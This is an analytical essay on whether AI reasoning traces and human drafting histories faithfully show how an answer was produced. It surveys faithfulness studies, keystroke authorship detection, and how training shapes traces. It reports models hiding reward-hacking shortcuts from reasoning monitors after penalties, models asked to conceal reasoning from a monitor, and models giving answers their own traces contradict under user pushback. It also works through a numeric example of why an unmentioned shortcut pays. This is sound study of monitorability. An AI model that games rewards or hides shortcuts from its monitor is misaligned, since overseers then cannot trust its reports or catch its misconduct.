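Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The model learned to produce a scrambled opening followed by normal sentences. None of its traces passed the checker, but it solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. This shows that a trace can help a model even if the trace as a whole isn't a valid derivation. It doesn't prove that the scrambled part was useful, because the intact sentences at the end may account for much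 of the improvement.

In another version, the team trained a model on traces taken from different problems. It answered 81.7% of problems correctly within the difficulty range it had trained on. The model without traces scored 87.6% on the same range, so the mismatched traces appear to have added nothing. Someone who saw only the high score and the neat working might well have credited the working for the score.

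Another test teaches a lesson similar to the one from Baaijen and Galbraith's students. The developers of iGSM had taken the models' short traces as evidence that the models plan which quantities they need. But the standard question always asks for the last quantity in the chain, so a model that simply works towards the end of the chain would also seem to be choosing its steps. When Puduppully and colleagues kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, more of the correct answers included unnecessary steps. The share rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems generated with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity that the original question had asked for. The models still left out unnecessary steps most of the time, but part of their apparent planning was a habit of working towards the original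 question's answer, which the standard test could not have revealed.

These models had 124 million parameters and learned only artificial problems, so the percentages can't be applied to today's leading systems. The experiments also didn't measure whether the traces reflected the models' internal computation. But they do give a reason not to assume that traces reliable on familiar problems will stay reliable on harder ones.

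### Needing a trace and understanding it

A trace can be necessary for an answer even if its words don't mean what they appear to mean, like the private abbreviations on the whiteboard. The model could also read a number from one line while the text seems to refer to another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, in theory, a transformer could learn to hide computation in ordinary-looking text so well that nobody could detect it.

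Some evidence also suggests that models don't easily do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models were prompted to hide what they were doing from a monitor during tasks that required them to write out their reasoning. The models struggled to do both. Models learn to write by imitating human text, so they should tend to use words in the usual way unless further training changes that. When a task requires many steps, a reader can reasonably expect to find some of the reasoning in the trace, but has to check the meaning of each step separately.

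The necessity argument also applies to a trace as a whole. A model may need several hundred tokens of reasoning to reach an answer but not need the line that begins "Wait". To find out whether that correction affected the answer, a researcher has to change it and let the model continue.

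## Whether a model's recorded revisions affect its answer

Researchers can test whether a recorded step affected a language model's answer by stopping its reasoning trace partway, changing the step and letting the model continue. This is called a counterfactual intervention. The model has no memory of the original step, because everything it carries from one token to the next is in the text or can be recomputed from it. Writing researchers can't run the same test on a student, who would remember her original sentence. The intervention therefore tests the fourth premise, that the recorded steps helped produce the result, more directly than a keystroke log can.

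### Altering a step

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried this on six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted changes that should affect everything after them, so they inserted steps that appeared to restate the options of a multiple-choice question. Some steps shifted the labels by one, so option A became option B. Others added a mistake to the option the model had originally chosen.

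Each insertion came in two versions. One read like an ordinary next step, and the other like backtracking, in which the model checks or revises its earlier work. The researchers placed the insertions near the beginning, middle or end of the trace.

A response was faithful if the model explicitly corrected the false step and kept its original answer, or accepted the step and changed its answer to match, for example from A to B after the labels moved. A response was unfaithful if the model accepted the new labels but kept its original answer, or rejected the step but changed its answer anyway.

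On GPQA, the collection of difficult science questions, the models responded faithfully between 45.5% and 58.1% of the time on average. They were generally more faithful to inserted backtracking than to ordinary steps. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, responded faithfully 40% of the time when the labels moved in an ordinary step and 69% of the time when they moved in a backtracking step. The pattern was less consistent on easier factual questions, where three of the six models were slightly less faithful to backtracking when the step added a mistake to an option.

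This is mildly encouraging for readers of a revision history, because a step that begins with "Wait" seems more likely than a plain one to affect what follows. But models don't usually shuffle a question's labels partway through an answer, and they may respond to such an unusual step differently than to their own corrections.

### Altering the conclusion

Xiong and colleagues also changed how traces ended. In some, they added a bare statement that began "But after considering all this, the correct answer is" and named a different option. In others, another language model wrote a plausible argument for a different option. The tested model then gave its final answer, either immediately or after writing an explanation.

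On GPQA, answers matched the altered conclusion 19.5% to 46.4% of the time on average, depending on the model, but results varied widely within those averages. The smallest model followed the bare statement 77% of the time when it had to answer at once, but only 23% when it could write an explanation first. For five of the six models, answering at once and explaining first led to different answers in roughly 30% to 50% of cases. The explanation after a trace can therefore contain new reasoning, so understanding how the model reached its answer requires reading both the trace and the explanation.

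Models can produce these low figures while still using their own reasoning. Suppose a trace spends forty lines establishing that the answer is B, but its last line gives the answer as C. Anyone who received such notes from a colleague would suspect a slip and choose B. A model that also chooses B is using the trace sensibly, because forty lines of argument are better evidence than one unsupported sentence.

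Xiong and colleagues still count this as unfaithful. They acknowledge that departing from a bad conclusion can make a model more accurate, but they care more about whether someone monitoring the trace could predict the answer. Their measure only compares the option in the altered conclusion with the option in the answer. A model that openly explained why it rejected the conclusion would therefore fail too, even though the first experiment counted an open correction as faithful.

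A mismatch could therefore mean that the model ignored the trace, relied on its earlier lines, or worked out the answer again. The results with plausible arguments are some evidence that the model didn't ignore the trace. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces followed a plausible argument 43% of the time and a bare statement 17% of the time when it could write an explanation, so it must have been using the trace. Further training that rewarded correct answers made this model less likely to adopt an altered conclusion, lowering the average rate from 40.8% to 29.9%. This drop could be both a problem for monitoring and an improvement in judgement.

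### How often a check changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied the revisions that models make without interference. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each point where a trace reached a possible answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

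More than 90% of reflections kept the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The models generated between 17% and 48% of their tokens after the first answer, but those later tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they reached a first answer early and then kept reasoning. On harder problems, they used more of the trace to reach a first answer. So a large number of checks doesn't show that the model found the question difficult.

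Corrections that change the answer are rare, but they matter. If a model's first answers are right on 70 problems out of 100 and its final answers are right on 73, then later revisions corrected the answer in at least three traces. Kang and colleagues also leave out any correction that comes before the first answer. If a model multiplies two numbers wrongly but fixes the mistake before giving its first answer, and that answer is right, they count the model as right the first time.

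To see what models learn from traces full of checking, they trained two smaller models on traces cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on traces with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

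Training on the extra checking had mostly made the models better at solving problems on the first attempt. Kang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the longer traces contained more ways to approach each problem. The result also suggests that a model trained on examples with a lot of rechecking may learn to recheck its answers even when this does little good.

### Scoring individual steps

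Whether the final answer changes is a crude measure, because a step can make a model more confident without changing its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, devised a finer one, the True-Thinking Score. They cut a trace after a given step, ask for the answer, and record the model's confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace. Then they slightly change the numbers in the step and measure the confidence again. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two differences:

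$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

Suppose a step states that 12 × 7 = 84. Changing 84 to 86 lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 91% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are also changed. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.04 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.17. The second measurement is needed because traces repeat themselves. If an earlier line also contains the 84, the model can recover the number from there, and the first measurement alone would make the step look nearly useless.

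Most steps score very low. When a 7-billion-parameter model worked on mathematics competition problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it shifted the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point on average. Among the newer models they have since added to the paper, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative on MATH, another set of competition problems, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

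A low score could simply mean that several steps do the same job, so that the model can spare any one of them. To see whether it could spare many at once, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces. Its accuracy stayed nearly the same, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on traces shortened in this way. Its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488 on average, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained.)

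Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one test, Zhao and colleagues introduced errors into the steps before a correct check, and the model sometimes failed to use the check and gave a wrong answer. This is stronger evidence than a low score that a check was decorative, because the check contained what the model needed to correct the error. The model was capable of using the check in some of these cases, since the researchers could correct up to about 51% of them by shifting its activations in a direction they had found by comparing high-scoring steps with low-scoring ones.

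The method works best on calculations, where a small change to a number makes a step wrong. It is less suited to a sentence such as "Let's try a different approach", which contains no number but may decide the course of the whole trace. Zhao and colleagues present the score as a way to find representative examples rather than a full account of how the steps depend on one another.

### Before and after the answer settles

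Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, examined where in a trace any steps with no effect tend to be. They tested three more recent open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately, which showed what it would have answered at that point.

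The answer usually settled abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the sentence that most raised the model's confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as any other. Scalena and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the problems.

Before the boundary, changes of answer appear to be real. In a good proportion of traces, gpt-oss-20b would have given a different answer with some confidence, then later abandoned it. When it worked through the same problem several times, it tended to pass through the same wrong answers, which suggests that they came from the problem rather than from chance variations in wording. If a model replaces one answer with another at this stage, a reader has good reason to think the revision helped produce the result.

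After the boundary, the model often went on hedging and rechecking, with little effect. The researchers tested this by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces and asking for the answer again:

| Share of numbers changed | Kept its answer, changes before the boundary | Kept its answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is slightly uneven. The model could still reread the original working when the researchers changed the later part of a trace, but when they changed the earlier part they removed everything after the boundary, including any later check that might have corrected the change. The paper's claim that the later text has "little to no impact" is also hard to accept, because the bottom row shows that changing half of the numbers in that text altered more than a quarter of the answers.

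A check can also be useful when it doesn't change the answer. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets the same total could have skipped the second sum, but would have noticed if the totals had differed. Deleting a check from a correct trace can't show whether the check would have caught a mistake. To find that out, researchers have to plant a mistake, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Scalena and colleagues note that the later text might serve other purposes, such as helping with follow-up questions. They studied only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning. On problems it could have answered immediately, an even larger share of the trace would probably come after the answer had settled. They did not test agents, and a long task such as editing a report may have no single answer to settle on.

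A reader who has only the text of a trace can't reliably locate the boundary, because phrases of doubt are common after it. Researchers with access to the model's activations can do better. A small network that Scalena and colleagues trained on gpt-oss-20b's activations detected the boundary within two sentences in 92% of traces on familiar kinds of problem.

### Right reasoning and a wrong answer

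A model can also change its answer without revising the trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence, by expressing doubt, citing experts or suggesting a wrong answer. In one example, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C on a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model worked through the options again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply to the user was D.

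The researchers looked at the first time each correct answer changed to a wrong one, and had a language model judge which answer the written reasoning supported. They ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, using 700 general-knowledge questions and 700 from a harder collection, MMLU-Pro. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Questions | Reasoning mode | First changes to a wrong answer | Reasoning still right | Reasoning not right |
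|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 (50.7%) | 33 |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 (12.8%) | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (14.6%) | 70 |

On the general-knowledge questions, turning reasoning on added only 11 cases of right reasoning with a wrong answer, but removed 123 cases in which the written reasoning failed too. The percentage of failures with right reasoning therefore rose mainly because the other kind of failure became much rarer. This makes the percentages weaker evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer.

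The gap seems to be real. GPT-4o read 100 of the traces said to support the right answer and agreed on 86, while declining to choose on 13. The researchers also measured which answer Qwen3-32B was most likely to give immediately after its reasoning. In 84% of these cases it was the correct one, even though the model's full reply gave a different one. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern, but it changed so few answers (14 on one set of questions and 17 on the other) that the result is only suggestive.

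Xiong and colleagues planted a bad conclusion, so a model could do well by departing from it, but here the models departed from a good one. In both cases, a reader who saw only the trace would have mispredicted the model's answer. The tonsil trace is a particularly misleading revision history because it records the model reconsidering its answer and deciding to keep it.

### People and models revising the same answers

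People often ask a model to review and improve its own work. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same three tasks, showed them an earlier answer, and asked them to agree or disagree with it and then answer again. In the first task, they read a film review and judged what rating out of ten the reviewer had given. In the second, they saw an answer to a mathematics question and chose which of four lines of reasoning was most likely to lead to it. In the third, they answered questions about the order of events in a passage.

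The people were crowdworkers, about 10 to 15 for each task. The figures show how much the second answers improved on the first, as a percentage of the first score:

| | Film ratings | Mathematics | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |
| Mistral Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
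| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |

People improved on every task, and no model did. The team also ran each model ten times and compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch. Revising made the film ratings significantly worse for all five models and usually made no clear difference on the other tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the order of events when it revised, by 3.5%, although the team writes that revision never produced a significant improvement.

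People had more room to improve than the models on two of the tasks. In putting events in order, they went from 38.2% to 40.0% correct, still below every model's first attempt. Their first film ratings were less accurate on average than any model's. But this can't explain the whole difference. The three best people began with film ratings about as accurate as the best model's, and their ratings improved by 24.8%. On the mathematics task, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both began at about 83%, and only the people improved.

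Next, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each of their mathematics answers was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one. With three options left, a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, no better than guessing, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 corrected only about 17%. Low rates are not surprising on questions the models had already failed, but they show that being told an answer is wrong may not be enough for a model to correct it.

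The models had some ability to detect their mistakes. Even without being told which answers were wrong, they changed wrong mathematics answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Their scores could still fall, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and is six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. It changes 5% of its right answers, which loses 4, and 30% of its wrong ones, which is 6. If it fixes a third of those 6, it gains 2 and finishes with 78.

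The comparison has several weaknesses. Asking models to agree or disagree probably encouraged them to disagree. When the team told them to revise a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, they made far fewer changes and their accuracy fell less, though it still fell. Most of the models were also old. The team added GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 on the mathematics task, where their accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points, but today's leading models are considerably stronger than either. All three tasks called for a short answer with a sentence or two of explanation, which is very different from redrafting an essay.

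### Revising a longer piece of work

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a task closer to ordinary writing. The models had to invent trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The new questions had to work the same way without copying existing ones.

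Each model wrote four questions at a time. When some failed, the researchers told the model which ones, asked it to explain what had gone wrong and write advice for itself, and had it try again. The models replaced only the failed questions, so the share of acceptable questions could not fall. It rose from 23% to 44%.

Among the retries that failed, 85% had the same kind of fault as the original, compared with about 75% if the faults had been drawn at random from the usual mix. Telling the model to try again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake. The riddle is one of the best-known questions on the test, but the model's reasoning included the claim that it was not on the test. On its second attempt, the model repeated this justification and submitted the riddle again.

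Weatherhead and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results don't show that people would have done better. Their graders were also language models, which agreed only moderately with human reviewers. But the repeated faults suggest that when a revision history includes a model's criticism of its first draft, that criticism is weak evidence that the second draft avoided the same problem.

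### Whether revision needs new information

Tao and colleagues argue that their models were bound to gain nothing. A model that rereads its own answer learns nothing new about the question, so, on their account, revising can't reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer. They support this with information theory, using cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the right answer. The average penalty has two parts:

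$$\text{average cross-entropy} = H(Y \mid X) + D$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ that remains after perfect use of the question $X$. $D$ is the extra penalty for the model's imperfect use of the question. Rereading an answer that the model worked out from the question can't reduce $H(Y \mid X)$, but it can reduce $D$ because the model gets another chance to use the information it already has.

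The question completely determines the answer to a sum such as 36 + 59, so the first part is zero and any error comes from the second. A student who finds a mistake by checking the sum has done more work on the same information. The evidence that models need written steps for long calculations suggests that they can also benefit from more work. But most of the models in this experiment had little chance to do more on their second attempts, because they had to reply in a fixed format with a brief comment. DeepSeek-R1 had more chance because it reasons before it replies, but it didn't improve consistently either.

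The human results also count against the argument. If people saw only the question and their own earlier answer, their improvement shows that revision can help without new information. If they had something extra, such as a memory of their first attempt or practice at the task, the conditions were not the same. People also revised one another's answers in some rounds, and if the average gains include those rounds, some of the improvement may have come from a second opinion. So the results show that these models gained little from revising under these instructions, but not that they couldn't have gained.

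The Draft Refinement Language Model from Yu and colleagues, which scrambles and rewrites its own drafts, is a clear counterexample to the general rule. It decides which drafts to keep using only its own score, without being told whether an answer is right. One of its tests was Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, one way to reach 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17 is 97 − 38 = 59, then 59 − 17 = 42, then 42 ÷ 3 = 14.

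On puzzles with five numbers, the system solved 14.0% after a single pass and 44.4% after 32 rounds of revision. Yu and colleagues also tried two variations with the same amount of computation:

| How the system revised | Countdown, five numbers | Difficult sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every new draft | 24.0% | 68.6% |
| Started again each round and kept the best draft | 30.6% | 77.0% |
| Revised the best draft so far | 44.4% | 93.9% |

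The first row shows that judgement matters, because a system that accepts every revision throws away good drafts as well as bad ones, much as the invented model with 80 right answers did. The second row shows that the system's gain did not come only from having more attempts.

The system has only six million parameters, and its developers trained it specifically to repair damaged puzzle solutions. It can also evaluate a draft by how well the parts fit together, which works better for sudoku than for an essay, because an essay can be coherent but wrong. Its success doesn't show that a chatbot will improve a report when a user asks for a second draft.

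The experiment is an unusually clear test of whether earlier drafts contributed to a result. When the system had to discard its best draft and start again, it solved far fewer puzzles, so the drafts it kept must have helped it reach the final answer. Every round of revision began with random scrambling, so the drafts could help produce the answer even if there was no reason behind each change.

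## Drafting histories produced under inspection

A draft written partly for an inspector can still help to produce the final text. The fifth premise is that the expectation of inspection did not shape the record, so the "This was" log would look the same if nobody were going to read it. Researchers call a change in the writing process reactivity when it comes from observing, recording or grading that process. Asking people to think aloud may have this effect, but volunteers in a writing experiment have much less reason to write for appearances than a student whose teacher suspects her of using AI. A developer can also train a model on grades that depend on how its reasoning looks.

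### Typing records as evidence of authorship

Some teachers now ask for a document's version history when they doubt that a student wrote it, and software companies offer programs that record typing as proof of authorship. Someone who pastes in an essay leaves one enormous insertion, while someone who composes it leaves pauses, bursts and corrections. One proposed test measures how irregular the typing is:

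$$\delta = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap between key presses and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Software that inserts characters at perfectly regular intervals scores 0. A person whose gaps average 0.3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.45 seconds, scores 1.5. According to *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026), the researchers who proposed the test reported that it strongly separated human writing from AI text inserted by software.

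But a person can also type words that someone else composed. According to the same paper, keystroke-based AI detectors wrongly treat signs of human typing as evidence of authorship, and none of the existing ones had allowed for transcription. Hesitations don't prove that the typist composed the text, because people also hesitate when they copy, as Roeser and colleagues' participants did.

Composing and transcribing do differ somewhat in their timing. The paper puts the difference at Cohen's *d* of about 1.28, which means that the averages for the two activities are 1.28 standard deviations apart. Psychologists would call that a large difference between groups, but it is too small for judging individuals. Suppose that the scores for both activities follow bell curves with the same spread, and that 50 out of 1,000 students copied their essays. A school could set the test at different levels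 of strictness:

| Share of honest students the test flags | Share of copiers it flags | Honest students flagged | Copiers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | about 10 | about 7 |
| 5% | 36% | about 48 | about 18 |
| 10% | 50% | 95 | 25 |

Even in the first row, the school would miss 43 of the 50 copiers, and more than half of its accusations would be false. Flagging more students would catch more copiers but make each accusation less reliable.

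*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) is more optimistic, stating that keystroke patterns can reliably distinguish copying from drafting, though the study it cites was still in preparation. It draws on research at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams.

The two papers may both be right, because the figure of 1.28 comes from an analysis of detectors that use only timing, applied to people trying to pass off transcribed text as their own. A testing organisation can also compare candidates who wrote under similar conditions and look at their edits and corrections. Someone copying a finished essay has little reason to reorganise it. A teacher with one essay typed at home has much less evidence, and would need to know how often the test flags honest students similar to the one who wrote it, including those who type slowly or write in a second language.

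### Typing the words and working out the ideas

Even with a perfect detector of copying, a teacher could not tell who did the thinking. One student might compose an essay on paper, then type it up with hardly a correction. Her log would record a transcription, though every idea in it was hers. Another might take his whole argument from a chatbot and spend two hours putting it into his own words. His log would show many real revisions, mostly to wording.

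A typing record is good evidence that a person typed the text, and it may help show who typed it. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* reports that people's writing processes are distinctive enough to help identify them under similar conditions. The record is weaker evidence that the typist chose the words, and even weaker evidence that the typist worked out the ideas.

People can stage a drafting history, so a convincing one doesn't prove that a student wrote the essay. A student without one hasn't necessarily cheated, since she may have drafted the essay somewhere else.

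### Three ways that training shapes a trace

Readers of a reasoning trace usually know which model generated it but not what the developer trained the model to write. Training can influence a trace through the examples the model imitates, the reward it receives for good answers, and any reward or penalty for the trace itself.

Much of a trace's human appearance comes from imitation, including phrases like the "Wait, I notice" in Liu and colleagues' training data, so readers should give its tone little weight. But imitation doesn't in itself penalise a model for revealing something.

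When the developer instead rewards correct answers, it grades the final answer, and training makes the model more likely to generate the kinds of text that led to high grades. This favours steps that help with the task, whether or not they help a reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes this point about monitors, the people or programs that read traces to predict what a model will do. Suppose a model softens a paragraph because the client dislikes bad news. If the report is equally good whether or not the trace mentions this reason, the reward does not encourage the model to mention it.

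Many developers also want shorter traces, because long ones are slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained for brevity mostly didn't drop the information a monitor needs, and their traces remained about as useful for monitoring. The training usually lowered faithfulness, but mainly because the models' final outputs became less consistent. The paper also notes that one model can write longer traces than another and still be much harder to monitor.

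Grading the content of the trace weakens it as evidence more than anything else does, because a model can avoid a penalty for admitting something by not admitting it. Suppose a model is writing a program that has to pass some tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut that works only on those tests passes 90% of the time. Passing earns one point, and the grader deducts half a point if the trace mentions a shortcut. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.6 points, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.4, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 0.9, so training would favour the unmentioned shortcut. A larger penalty wouldn't help, since it would apply only to the mention. If the grader never saw the trace, both kinds of shortcut would earn 0.9, and the model would gain nothing by not mentioning the shortcut.

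After such training, a trace that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that the model took none. A trace that mentions one is still informative, perhaps more than before, because the model mentioned it despite the penalty.

Grading can affect a trace even if the grader sees only the final output. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which a model reads which objects activate a detector and works out whether a new object will. The researchers penalised the model for using the word "detector" in its output, and checked whether the word also became rarer in its trace. As the title indicates, penalising the output can also change the trace. A developer who penalises a model for admitting to shortcuts in its replies may therefore make it less likely to mention them in its trace.

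### Google's test of a penalty on reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small existing run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on reasoning.

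Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

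In a similar Google run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore likely caused the decline, rather than something else that changes during training.

An invented example shows how this affects a reader who relies on traces. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 solutions are hacks at the start of the run and 126 are at the end, and that honest solutions never mention hacking. At the start, 911 traces don't mention hacking, and about 11 of those (1.2%) come from hacks. At the end, 920 traces don't mention it, and about 46 of those (5%) come from hacks. A trace that doesn't mention hacking would still usually come from an honest solution, but a reader who assumed it did would be wrong about four times as often by the end.

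The result comes from one small run, so the percentages may not hold for a leading model. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. A count of hacking-related terms can also fall if a model starts describing the same behaviour in other words, which a careful reader might still understand.

The result agrees with 2025 research by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which Davies and Bearman (2026) cite in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Baker and colleagues reported that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can lead it to hide its intentions rather than change its behaviour. A small amount of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but too much led them to hide their intentions. The practice is tempting because a developer may see real improvement at first.

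*Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that developers should train models to write informative traces, concentrating on the least informative ones. This also involves grading the trace, but it rewards disclosure instead of penalising it. It could well work, but if a developer uses a test of informativeness as the reward, a high score on that test becomes weak evidence that the training worked, and someone would need to check the traces with a different test.

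### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have also exposed the reasoning of their main models to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. According to a passage quoted in the comments on the post, it was limited to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. A reader would therefore have more reason to be cautious about the model's revision history for a business document than for a program.

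Exposure means that the grade could depend on the reasoning, with an effect that would vary with what the grader rewarded, but it doesn't prove that the traces are misleading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. He thinks the models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their output, so training on the output affects both. The post also warns that if Anthropic uses these traces as examples for later models, those models could inherit any habit of leaving things out.

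The post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded some models' reasoning. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reported no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. GPT-5.5 was not among the affected models. Redwood Research reviewed the investigation and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident raised about releasing the affected models. So accidental grading doesn't always do detectable harm, and it makes sense to test each affected model instead of dismissing all its traces.

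### Shaping without intention

A student who fakes a drafting history knows she is doing it. She has to imagine what a teacher will look for and keep the false history consistent. Training can shape a model's trace without any such awareness or planning, because it only has to make some kinds of text more likely. The model in Google's run may never have represented the idea of an inspector, and its developer had not set out to make it hide anything.

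A closer human comparison might be a pupil who has spent years getting marks for showing her working. She may have learned, without meaning to deceive anyone, to write the tidy steps examiners like even when she sees the answer at once. But she would probably remember seeing it at once, and a teacher could ask her about that.

To test whether models can deliberately stage a reasoning trace, researchers have asked them to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that several leading models were surprisingly bad at this. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with more post-training and with longer reasoning.

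Newer results are less reassuring. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI found substantially more control in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors, and Anthropic found slightly more in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. But this is a high baseline, because according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model.

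Davies and Bearman point out that a model may be able to control its reasoning without using that ability to mislead anyone. For someone reading a revision history, it matters just as much that a model unable to control its trace on request may still produce one shaped by training. A low score on these tests is therefore stronger evidence against deliberate staging than against a misleading trace.

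### What developers would need to disclose

An outsider can't tell from a trace whether the developer graded it. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five things about each major model:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw traces and check relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how faithful the traces are
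- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system
- how much reading the traces improves monitoring, compared with watching only the model's actions

The request most relevant to training is the one about faithfulness. It is for developers to report faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, the later stage in which they shape a model's behaviour with examples and rewards. If a model mentioned 80% of influential hints before this stage and 50% after it, an outsider would know that something in the training had made its traces less open, but not what.

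They also want several kinds of test, because each detects a different problem. Besides planting hints and altering steps, developers would reword traces without changing their apparent meaning. If the model had encoded information in the exact wording, its performance should fall.

Davies and Bearman audited the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave all three full marks for reporting how much traces improve monitoring, but only partial marks on the other four points. The companies also measure faithfulness and readability differently, which makes their models hard to compare.

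Davies and Bearman leave training pressure off their list. This is practical, because outsiders often can't verify it and developers are unlikely to reveal commercially sensitive details of their training. But scores alone aren't enough, because a model may pass a test with planted hints only because its training happened to include similar ones, and then leave out other influences that nobody tested.

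To judge a trace properly, an outsider would also want to know whether any grader saw the reasoning and, if so, in what share of episodes, on which kinds of task and how late in training. It would also help to know what the grader rewarded or penalised, and whether the training examples included reasoning that someone had rewritten. The developer could disclose much of this in a paragraph without revealing how it makes its models capable.

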